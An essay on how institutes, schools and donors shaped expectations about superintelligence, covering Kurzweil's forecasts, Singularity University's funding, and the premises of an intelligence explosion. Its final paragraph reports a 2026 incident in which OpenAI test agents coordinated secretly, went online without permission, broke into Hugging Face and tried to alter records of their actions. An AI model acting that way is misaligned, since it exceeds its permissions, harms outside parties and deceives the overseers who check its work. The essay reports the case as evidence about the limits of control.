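# Organisations and funders that shaped expectations about superintelligence and transformative AI

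## What an expectation is and how an organisation can change it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the 1990s, the people who took either prospect seriously met largely on a few mailing lists and had little funding. Today several of the largest technology companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and governments use the terms in official documents. In between, a small number of institutes, training companies, foundations and donors told entrepreneurs, philanthropists and the public what to expect. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partly to personal ties between the investor Peter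 Thiel, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who belonged to one of those lists.

An expectation is a belief about what a technology will do and when, shared widely enough to guide money, careers or policy. An engineer's private opinion that machines will outthink people by 2030 becomes an expectation once investors, students and ministries plan around the same date. It is hard to measure how much organisations changed expectations over these thirty years, because computers also improved enormously. People may have changed their minds because somebody persuaded them or because they had tried the machines.

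### The common origin

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the oldest of the arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought human survival depended on building it early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

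The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the argument to a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the name Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the world stop working. He based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He was more pessimistic than Good about control, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that a law against building it would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

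In the same essay, Vinge argued against Eric Drexler, an engineer who also expected superhuman machines soon but thought people could confine them and use their results safely. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson in 1986, the same year he published *Engines of Creation*, a book about building things molecule by molecule. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), a participant's account of the period, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the institute aimed to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use.

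Bostrom had come to these ideas through another group, the Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Members were transhumanists, people who want technology to extend human lifespans and abilities, and most early members leaned libertarian. The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list may have mattered more, since many people first encountered transhumanist views there in the mid-nineties. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg on the list. The list also led to new organisations. In an October 1997 post, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom listed sister groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston and mentioned a meeting that Sunday with David Pearce to plan a British one. Within months the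 two had founded the World Transhumanist Association.

An exchange from September 1998 gives a fair idea of the level of debate. The economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge for a definition of the Singularity and a mechanism. Hanson pointed out that growth had accelerated hugely over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become much faster without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, another regular, answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power to show up in the figures. In his reply, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge cut the claim to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become harder to understand. Asked to bet, he ranked a very abrupt takeoff as the most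 likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never master the complexity of large software. Hanson gave up, complaining that "Singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalls that all this came before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. Some of the later money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. Two of its founders, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, met in Oxford in 2009 and later set up Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

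Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) objects in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that longtermism lets investors present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty and concentrated wealth as a means of steering civilisation.

### How a forecast can help to bring about what it predicts

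Sociologists have studied what happens once people act on a forecast, and most of this work began with technologies more ordinary than superintelligence. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (fine filters for liquids and gases) and the international race for high-definition television.

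Membrane research is an example of this process. Somebody describes a promising field that barely exists. Firms cannot tell whether the promise is sound, but they can see that rivals and foreign governments might be moving, and none wants to come last, so they start their own research programmes. Everybody else then takes each programme as evidence that the field is real, and a manager who could have ignored membranes a few years earlier now has to explain why the firm has no membrane strategy. One person interviewed by the sociologist van Lente took even his visit as a sign that the field mattered.

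Later work on AI cites an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, for the general account of how expectations work. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises the account as saying that promising a technology creates the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise likelier to come true. Scholars in this field call such expectations "performative". Both that word and "promise" cause confusion. In ordinary speech, a person who promises takes on an obligation. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, explains that sociologists use the word more loosely, for a picture of the future that many people repeat and that leads them and others to act, with nobody in particular bound to deliver. Good and Vinge made promises in this looser sense, without undertaking to build anything.

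The effect should be strongest when there is no product to inspect. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) single out applications that have not reached the market, whose practical value is unproven but which still need sustained investment. AGI was in that position for decades.

Vagueness also helps an expectation gather allies. Hanson treated it as a defect in the idea of the Singularity, and it does make a forecast harder to test. But Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on van Lente's later work, argues that technologies with broad or ill-defined uses attract a more varied following and survive disappointment better, because supporters can revise the promise without giving it up. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI "deep hype", a promise about a future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can check it now. That description fits talk of a transformed civilisation better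 than it fits dated forecasts such as Good's, whose deadline has passed, and Vinge's, whose deadline falls in 2030.

One weakness of the theory is that an expectation can attract money that is then spent on something else. Bostrom reported that by 2005, research under the name "nanotechnology" was receiving billions of dollars a year worldwide, but little of it resembled Drexler's plan for machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, and mainstream researchers were distancing themselves from Drexler.

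The other difficulty is that causation may run the other way. Vinge expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as the event drew near because its symptoms would accumulate, as automation reached higher and higher jobs and radical ideas spread in months instead of decades. On that view, the technology produces the expectation, and the people who write essays and hold conferences are early observers with little effect on the outcome. Both processes can happen at once, and a rise in belief looks much the same under either.

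### What organisations do, and who pays

*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) calls intermediaries that specialise in producing and selling knowledge about the future "promissory organizations". The organisations that spread ideas about superintelligence partly fit this description, though several gave their knowledge away for free and some also did a lot of other work.

The most visible of their activities is persuading people through books, essays, talks and open letters. Convening people at a conference or on a mailing list may teach them few new facts, but it shows them that other capable people take the idea seriously, which can be enough to make them feel safe acting on a private opinion. Selecting and training people puts believers, or at least people who know the arguments, into companies, universities and ministries, though the effect may take ten years to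 appear. Paying for research creates jobs and publications in a subject that had none. Investing in companies changes the technology itself, so it can make a forecast come true.

One organisation often does several of these things. The Foresight Institute's *About* page lists grants, events, prizes and fellowships.

The kind of money matters because funders want different things in return. A donor who makes a gift asks for little beyond a general purpose. The entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it, enough to fund a few people for three years, started Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. A grant pays for a stated piece of work, usually after an application. Bostrom won one from the European Research Council in 2015, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo,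 2018). Sponsorship pays for an event or a programme, and the sponsor gets its name on it or a place among the participants. NASA was a sponsor of the 1993 symposium, but sponsoring a symposium does not mean endorsing its papers.

Students or their employers pay tuition because they expect useful knowledge or contacts, so a school's income depends on how appealing its message is, whether or not the message is right. Equity is a share in a company. An investor with equity in an AI company gains when other people expect more of AI, because that raises the company's value even before it earns anything. Donors who own shares in AI companies have the same interest, so a large gift doesn't prove that the donor is impartial.

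The categories overlap. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, to run a worldwide research programme. The institute then distributed the money to researchers as grants.

### Three grades of evidence for influence

Suppose that an invented body, the Tern Institute, runs a one-week course on superintelligence for forty young founders and puts the lectures online.

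The weakest grade of evidence is reach, meaning that people were exposed to the idea. For example, all forty founders attended, and 200,000 people watched a lecture. These numbers are easy to collect and set an upper limit on the direct effect, but that effect could be zero. Some viewers already agreed, some kept disagreeing, and some left after a minute.

Testimony is better evidence. Five years later Ines, one of the forty, runs an AI company and tells an interviewer that the week at Tern changed her plans. She knows things about her own reasons that no outsider does. But people simplify their pasts when they retell them. Ines may have applied because she was already leaning towards AI, and a single week makes a better story than two years of gradual change. Tern will also quote her in its next appeal to donors, and it won't look for the founders who forgot the week.

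Counterfactual influence is the difference Tern made compared with what would have happened without it, so measuring it requires an estimate of that alternative. Suppose eighty equally good candidates applied and Tern drew lots for the forty places. Five years later, twelve of those who attended run AI companies, as do nine of those who lost the draw. The best estimate is that the course produced three of the twelve, though Tern would list all twelve in its brochure. With groups this small, even the difference of three could be luck, and nobody can say whether Ines is one of them.

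In practice, institutes usually choose the strongest applicants rather than drawing lots, and those applicants would probably have done well anyway. The better the judges are at choosing, the more impressive the list of alumni becomes, and the less it reveals about the institute's own effect. The Foresight Institute advertises a record of supporting Nobel laureates decades before their acclaim. It gave its prize to the biochemist David Baker in 2004, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The judges evidently recognised his talent early, but this doesn't show whether the prize changed his research.

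Without random assignment, the evidence has to come from rougher comparisons. A historian can look for what a person wrote before the supposed influence, or for people who reached the same view with no contact with the organisation. Dates also help. If opinion moved just after a striking technical result and hardly at all after a famous book, the result is the more likely cause. Close reading of the texts cannot show whether they changed readers' expectations. Barkett analysed how essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic present AGI as inevitable, but notes that the method does not establish whether readers believed them.

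The same caution applies to the best-known endorsements. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller, which shows its reach. Ough reports that Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator and would soon help to found OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. This falls short even of full testimony that the book changed his expectations, because he was comparing it with others on the subject and so had evidently been reading about it already.

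## Singularity University and the idea of exponential progress

Many business people first heard of the singularity through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition before he became known as a forecaster. In 2008 he helped found Singularity University, a school in Silicon Valley, with Peter Diamandis, a physician and space entrepreneur who chaired the X Prize Foundation.

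Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil is more confident than Vinge about what comes afterwards. He expects people to merge with their machines, so the civilisation that follows will still be human but far more intelligent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay hosted by the University of Southern California, explains that in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by shooting off towards infinity. Kurzweil accepts that real growth rates stay finite, but uses the term because the change would look like a sudden break to an ordinary human living through it.

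### The argument and its weak points

The forecast rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so improvement speeds up. Chip designers, for example, use today's computers to design faster ones.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gives a simple mathematical model of accelerating progress in computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = kW, or exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W. Now the logarithm of W grows exponentially, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. (The final formula he prints gives slower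 growth, with an exponent that rises with the square of time, but his equations give the faster result.) The model depends on the same effort always producing the same proportional improvement. If people make the easy discoveries first, k falls over time and the acceleration can disappear.

Forecasts of exponential progress depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Thirty steps of one metre each cover 30 metres. If the first step is one metre and each later step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps cover 2^30 − 1 metres, or about 1.07 billion, which is nearly 27 times round the Earth. Now suppose that a technology's capacity doubles in the first year, but each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. Thirty doublings then take about 164 years instead of 30. After 30 years only fourteen doublings are complete, and capacity has grown about 16,000-fold instead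 of a billion-fold. The slowdown would be hard to notice in the first few years, because the third doubling takes only about 11 weeks longer than the first.

Kurzweil supports his claim that computing power per dollar keeps doubling with a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, plotted by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years. It fell to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to about one year by 2001. He quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who disagreed and regarded Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) as "a set of industry expectations and goals". This is very close to Van Lente's account of how promises turn into requirements. Chip firms plan for the next doubling because they expect their rivals to reach it, and the trend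 lasts as long as customers will pay for it. Kurzweil answers that the trend is older than the chip industry and already appears in the tabulating machines of the 1890 census. This is a fair reply to Isaac, but a long record doesn't show that the next doubling will be affordable.

In his 2005 review of the book, the economist John Quiggin also called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's whole case. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the review under a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. That comparison was easier to defend in 2005, when machines could not hold a conversation.

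Kurzweil recognises that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. His second premise is that a new technology takes over whenever the old one levels off. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But Kurzweil's chart of computing shows only the successful technologies, chosen with hindsight, and gives no reason why a successor must arrive on time. Airliners got faster for decades, then stopped getting faster because no affordable successor to the subsonic jet appeared.

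Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would follow. He was roughly right that computing power would keep growing but wrong about the material. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but they make them of silicon, and nanotube computers haven't replaced silicon ones.

The third step goes from computing power to intelligence. Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second. That comes to 20 million billion calculations a second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the date slips by only ten doublings, or about ten years at one doubling a year. This kind of reasoning led to his best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, which Orf (2026) traces to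 1999 in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*.

Kurzweil concedes that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", since somebody still has to supply the software. He found it most compelling to copy the brain, first by slicing and scanning dead brains and then, by about 2030, by sending billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of living ones. The AI systems of the 2020s came from another approach he mentioned, training large artificial neural networks on written documents. He expected computers to read and understand text on their own in the 2010s, which was only a little early. He therefore predicted the outcome more accurately than the method, and the method that succeeded needed enormous amounts of computing, which supports his case.

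The last step in Kurzweil's argument goes from human-level AI to the singularity in 2045. He argues that a computer that reaches human level must soon pass it, because machines think faster and can copy what they learn to one another in seconds. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He still holds to his dates for human-level AI and the singularity, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), which gives the increase as millionfold.

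The argument is weakest here. A scientist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for cells to grow and for patients in a trial to get better or worse. "A century of progress" also has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled in the past ten years, as he claims. Hanson's objection to Vinge, that faster computers had barely affected growth, also applies. And the merger might not be good for the people who undergo it. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes to a brain "the person who remains may not even be you", in a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints.

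Some of Kurzweil's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 fast wireless internet would be everywhere and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. Fast wireless internet did arrive, though a few years late in many places, but the contact lenses did not. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, guessed that within fifty years a drug would let people eat all they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him it would take five to ten. Twenty-three years later, the successful weight-loss drugs work mainly by reducing appetite instead. These examples suggest that Kurzweil is better at forecasting computing than technology that has to work on or inside the human body, and the merger he predicts for 2045 requires both.

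### From a book to a school

Diamandis said the idea for the school came from *The Singularity Is Near*, as Pae reported in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*. Its founders met at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley on 20 September 2008, and Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009.

NASA (2009) announced that it would lease space at its Ames centre to Singularity University, and listed the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the school's founders. It later clarified that Worden had hosted the founding conference and offered ideas, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it. Even so, an address on a NASA campus probably made a new, unaccredited school look more established than it was.

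Companies could become "corporate founders" of Singularity University by giving it money. Google was the first, and the design software company Autodesk became one in February 2010. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity that supports entrepreneurs, joined that August, Nokia in November, and the biotechnology company Genentech in early 2012. Cisco and the investment firm ePlanet were also on the list by 2015.

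The best-known course was a summer programme, first called the Graduate Studies Program and later the Global Solutions Program. According to a 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, the programme took 40 students from more than 1,200 applicants in 2009, its first year, and 80 from 1,600 in 2010. An archived copy of a later *Singularity University* entry gives over 3,000 applicants a year for 80 places, an acceptance rate below 3%. Tuition was $25,000, though most students had full or partial scholarships.

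Brad Templeton, who chaired the computing track, described the ten-week summer programme in *Singularity University summer GSP now free*. Students came from about 30 countries, with only 10–15% from North America. They spent five weeks in lectures on a dozen fields and then five weeks in teams, each planning a project that might help a billion people within ten years. One of the original ten fields combined AI, robotics and cognitive computing. The others included biotechnology, energy, space, law and finance. Kurzweil co-headed the forecasting track.

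Singularity University ran a shorter course for executives, which in 2013 lasted ten days, cost $15,000 and was held about three times a year for 40 people at a time. It also ran SU Labs, an incubator for start-ups, including some that began as summer projects. In 2012 it bought Singularity Hub, a technology news site, and the Singularity Summit, a conference previously run by the Singularity Institute. It worked abroad through local partners, who held summits and sold courses under its name. By 2019 these partners included franchises in Brazil and Australia. The business school INSEAD agreed to design executive courses with it, starting with one on AI and machine learning.

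### Who paid

For its first few years, the school was a non-profit funded by tuition and sponsorship. It began converting to a for-profit company in 2012, and in 2013 the new owner, Singularity Education Group, took over the name. The group is a benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its shareholders but also commits to a social purpose.

In January 2015, Singularity University (2015) announced that Google would pay it $1.5 million a year for two years to make the summer programme free. Sponsors of local competitions already paid for many of the students, and Google's money covered the rest. At the old price, 80 places would have cost $2 million. Google's yearly payment equalled the fees for 100 executive places at $15,000 each. That was nearly as much as the whole regular executive programme could bring in before teaching costs, since the 2013 timetable had only about 120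 places a year.

That dependence became public in February 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the school had lost Google's funding and dismissed 14 people. The magazine also reported allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student, that an executive had helped in a theft and that the school had discriminated against staff. Rob Nail, the chief executive, replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned the earlier non-profit and people who had since left, and that outside auditors had repeatedly found the school's employment practices compliant.

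Nail's account of the funding differed from Bloomberg's mainly in the order of events. He said the school had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the summer programme, and that Google then reduced its support for the programme because of the postponement, while continuing to pay for another start-up scheme. By his account, the 14 people lost their jobs because they had no programme to run. In both accounts, the free summer course had stopped and Google had cut its funding.

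Nail also welcomed new investors, and the company raised $32 million in 2018 in a round that Boeing helped to lead. Such investors need the company to grow, and a free course for 80 students would not help it do that. Some of the faculty complained that year about the attention to profit.

In November 2019, Singularity University's CEO, Rob Nail, left and the company told staff that it would cut jobs, about 60 of them according to a person familiar with the plan. Many of those affected heard the news while working at a summit in Athens, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019). The school moved from the NASA campus to offices in Santa Clara the same year.

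Singularity University survives mostly as a business that sells courses to executives. It held executive courses in November 2025 and April 2026, and the next starts in May 2027. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days in a Mountain View hotel for $15,900, excluding the room, with places for 120 people. The course is half as long as in 2013 but costs slightly more, so the price per day has more than doubled, from $1,500 to $3,180. A full class paying the list price would bring in $1.9 million, more than Google's yearly grant. The South African partner, by contrast, now spreads its executive programme over twelve months so that managers can put what they learn into practice, according to TechSmart (2026).

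The school's most expensive product is Abundance360, now its top programme. Diamandis started it in 2013 as an invitation-only group for people interested in fast-moving technology and longer lives. Members get an annual summit, workshops, a forum and question sessions with him. One price list for 2026, on Abundance360's application page, ranged from $10,000 for online attendance to $45,000 for patrons. Abundance360's *Abundance Waitlist Application* gives the lowest fee as $11,000 and describes the members as more than 600 entrepreneurs, investors and chief executives with businesses worth between $10 million and $10 billion. If 600 members each paid $11,000, the programme would take in $6.6 million a year, over four times what Google used to give.

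This changes what the school has reason to say. Google paid for a course about poverty, water and disease, while Abundance360 members pay to hear what to build or invest in next and will probably renew only if the future still sounds full of opportunities. In Abundance360's *A Private Community for Leaders Who Dare to Go Big*, Diamandis says his mission is to help entrepreneurs create "a hopeful, compelling and abundant future". He may well believe this, but the fees would reward him for saying it even if he didn't. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) also portrays him as a salesman for a much longer life, in an industry where investors see the chance of huge returns.

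### What the students learned

Staff and outside observers agreed that, despite its name, Singularity University was not really about the singularity. It mainly taught "exponential thinking", which meant expecting technologies to improve by a steady percentage each year and so to surprise people who plan for linear progress. This is the first premise of Kurzweil's argument for the singularity, taught without the conclusion. A manager can accept that solar panels or gene sequencing will keep getting cheaper without believing anything about superintelligence.

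The school's Berlin event in 2018 was typical of how it presented the idea to companies. Its organiser, Stephan Balzer, told DW's *Hyping the future* (2018) that German managers hadn't grasped how fast their industries would change, and that companies which missed the change would be among its victims. One speaker said 3D printing would soon end the need to try on shoes in a shop, because people could scan their feet at home and have a local printer make a pair within hours. Eight years later, most people still buy their shoes ready-made. DW cited researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had found that 3D printing improved by about 29% a year, which by their measure is a doubling every 2.4 years. At that rate, a technology becomes some 18 times better in a decade, while one that doubles every year becomes about 1,000 times better. Both are exponential, as is the growth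 of a savings account at 2% interest, so a shoe manufacturer can learn very little from the word without knowing the rate.

A critic in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, remembered learning exponential thinking in the 1970s, when the Club of Rome and the biologist Paul Ehrlich used it to predict the collapse of civilisation. Teachers then also said that human minds had to be trained to see the curve. The same mathematics has supported both despair and optimism in different decades, which suggests that the conclusion depends mostly on which curve the teacher chooses to extend. In a reply below the article, a participant named Ciotola wrote that most people at the school, Ciotola included, weren't transhumanists, and valued it as a place to discuss almost any idea across disciplines. The critic suspected that people who shared a faith in technology would seem more varied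 to each other than to an outsider.

The current executive course is no closer to Kurzweil's conclusion. Of the 25 sessions that Singularity University lists from a recent class, four have "AI" in the title and none has "superintelligence". The AI sessions cover using AI at work, leading teams that use it and redesigning jobs around it. A session on "transcending human biology" also covers merging minds with machines. The course achieves its aim if executives reorganise their companies around AI tools, whether or not they accept Kurzweil's prediction for 2045.

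In 2015 Singularity University picked five projects from its summer programme as success stories: a landmine detector, a monitor for beehives, medical deliveries by drone, the recovery of metals from discarded electronics, and a test that detects microRNA, small molecules in the body that can be signs of disease. Its account of the 2015 class adds a team that worked on detecting dengue and Zika. All of these projects applied technology to particular problems, and none tried to build AGI or make it safe. The car-sharing company Getaround also came out of the school, but its business is not evidence of what its founders expected of machine intelligence.

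The exception is Abundance360, which gave its March 2026 meeting the theme "the rise of superintelligence and humanoid robots", according to its *Abundance Summit 2026*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the speakers. By then several of the world's richest companies had been naming superintelligence as their goal, so the programme may have been responding to an interest its members already had. That November, Fortune used the singularity as the title of a package of articles that drew on Kurzweil and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI. It introduced Kurzweil as a futurist who advises a company making brain-computer interfaces, and did not mention the school. Kurzweil's books and the AI companies' products are both likelier reasons for the return of the word "singularity" than the school's course, which seldom covered it.

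Singularity University claims that its executive programme has more than 15,000 alumni, of whom over 92% say it helped their personal or professional development and over 80% say they could apply what they learned. Many alumni told Bloomberg that it had taught them new concepts and helped them to think more expansively. These answers suggest that customers were satisfied, and some may have changed their plans as a result, but they don't show whether the programme changed anyone's view of AGI.

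A better test would have cost little while the summer programme was running. The school turned away more than 2,900 applicants a year, and those it nearly accepted would have been similar to the 80 it admitted. Someone could have asked both groups, before the course and again a year later, when they expected human-level AI and what they planned to do about it. For the executives, even a before-and-after survey with no comparison group would be more informative than a satisfaction score. No such survey seems to have been published.

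## The Singularity Institute and the idea of an intelligence explosion

In 2012, Singularity University bought a conference from an older charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute expected a different kind of future from the one Kurzweil predicted by extending trends. It built on Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In an intelligence explosion, the technology also does the research, so each improvement speeds up the next and the doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of ten. Mathematically, infinitely many would fit into five years, so some physical limit has to end the process. Kurzweil's curve also rises faster than an exponential,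 but in his model the extra speed comes from growing spending, whereas in Good's argument it comes from better researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the condition for an intelligence explosion mathematically. With hardware held fixed, the quality of AI algorithms, A, improves at the rate dA/dt = θ·A^φ·L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour, θ is a constant, φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ captures how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ equals 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which is the explosion, and below 1 it falls. This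 version of the model assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments never limits the researchers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how a small difference can lead to very different outcomes. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down. Had a few of the neutrons not come out late, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same figure of 1.0006. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has worked out an equivalent number for AI, as Fermi had done in advance for the reactor, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

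### Four premises

The argument depends on AI becoming as good at AI research as today's researchers. This looks possible in principle, since human brains are physical objects and can do AI research. But that doesn't show when it will happen, and Vinge thought programmers might never master software of the necessary size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems at Anthropic wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. However, GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects lasting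 months.

Such AI must also be able to speed up AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, has already cut the training time of language models by 1%. Computers have helped to design better computers for decades without an explosion, which a sceptic could cite as evidence against one. Chan and colleagues reply that people still did most of that work, while AI is taking over a growing share of AI research. The work left to people limits the speed-up. If AI eliminates 90 days of a 100-day project, the project still takes ten days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold until AI takes over the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model where research capacity depends on how fast effective computing power grows and how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In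 the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research capacity grows.

The third premise, that returns do not fall off quickly, is the most disputed. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal improvement, and researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the outcome Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. He answers that evolution did not take exponentially longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had taken to produce *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. How brains evolved is also weak evidence about what engineers can do with software.

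Robin Hanson, the economist who had pressed Vinge for a mechanism in 1998, took a middle position, which he and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, no single AI would matter much beside a world economy of billions of people, so growth would speed up gradually and everywhere. Even this gradual change would be fast, since Hanson's own model has the economy doubling in between a month and a year. The two outcomes would call for different policies, because a government can respond more easily to an economy-wide boom than to one laboratory that overtakes everybody within weeks.

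Economists have since tried to measure the returns with a single number, r = λ/(1−φ). Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain and come from a period when people did the research.

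A shortage of computing power may well hold back an intelligence explosion too, because an AI researcher with a good idea still has to test it. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024, as the relative prices changed. Their basic model found that the two are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2.58, where anything above 1 allows an explosion), so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, gave an elasticity of −0.10. This is in effect zero, which means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.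 Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in the largest systems. They sometimes can already, and an AI that was better at designing them would ease the computing constraint further. Time is another constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad depends strictly on the AI's goals. The last premise is that those goals need not match ours, because intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goals without determining what they are. A chess program that improves, for example, still has the goal of winning at chess. One objection is that developers choose how to train their systems and can correct bad behaviour before a system becomes powerful. AI could also speed up safety research. But an incident in 2026 showed the limits of developers'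 control. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents separate tests of their hacking skills, and the agents were not supposed to communicate. According to Chan and colleagues, they set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The agents were far from superintelligent, and people did find out, but the incident makes it harder to assume that a system will keep to the task its developers intended.

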